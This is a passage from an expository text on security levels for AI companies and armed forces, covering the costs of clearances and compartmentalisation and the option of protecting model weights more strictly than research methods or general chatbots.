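At the highest security levels, lost work is a much greater burden than the price of equipment. Thiergart thinks that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of its engineers are not US citizens. She also expects that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow research unacceptably, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can choose different levels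 for different assets. It could protect its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2, sparing most of its staff the heaviest restrictions.

An armed force can make the same kind of choice between models. It gains little by guarding a general chatbot at SL5 when an enemy can download one almost as good. A model trained on secret reports deserves the strictest protection the force can manage, even if that makes the model slower to update and available to fewer people.
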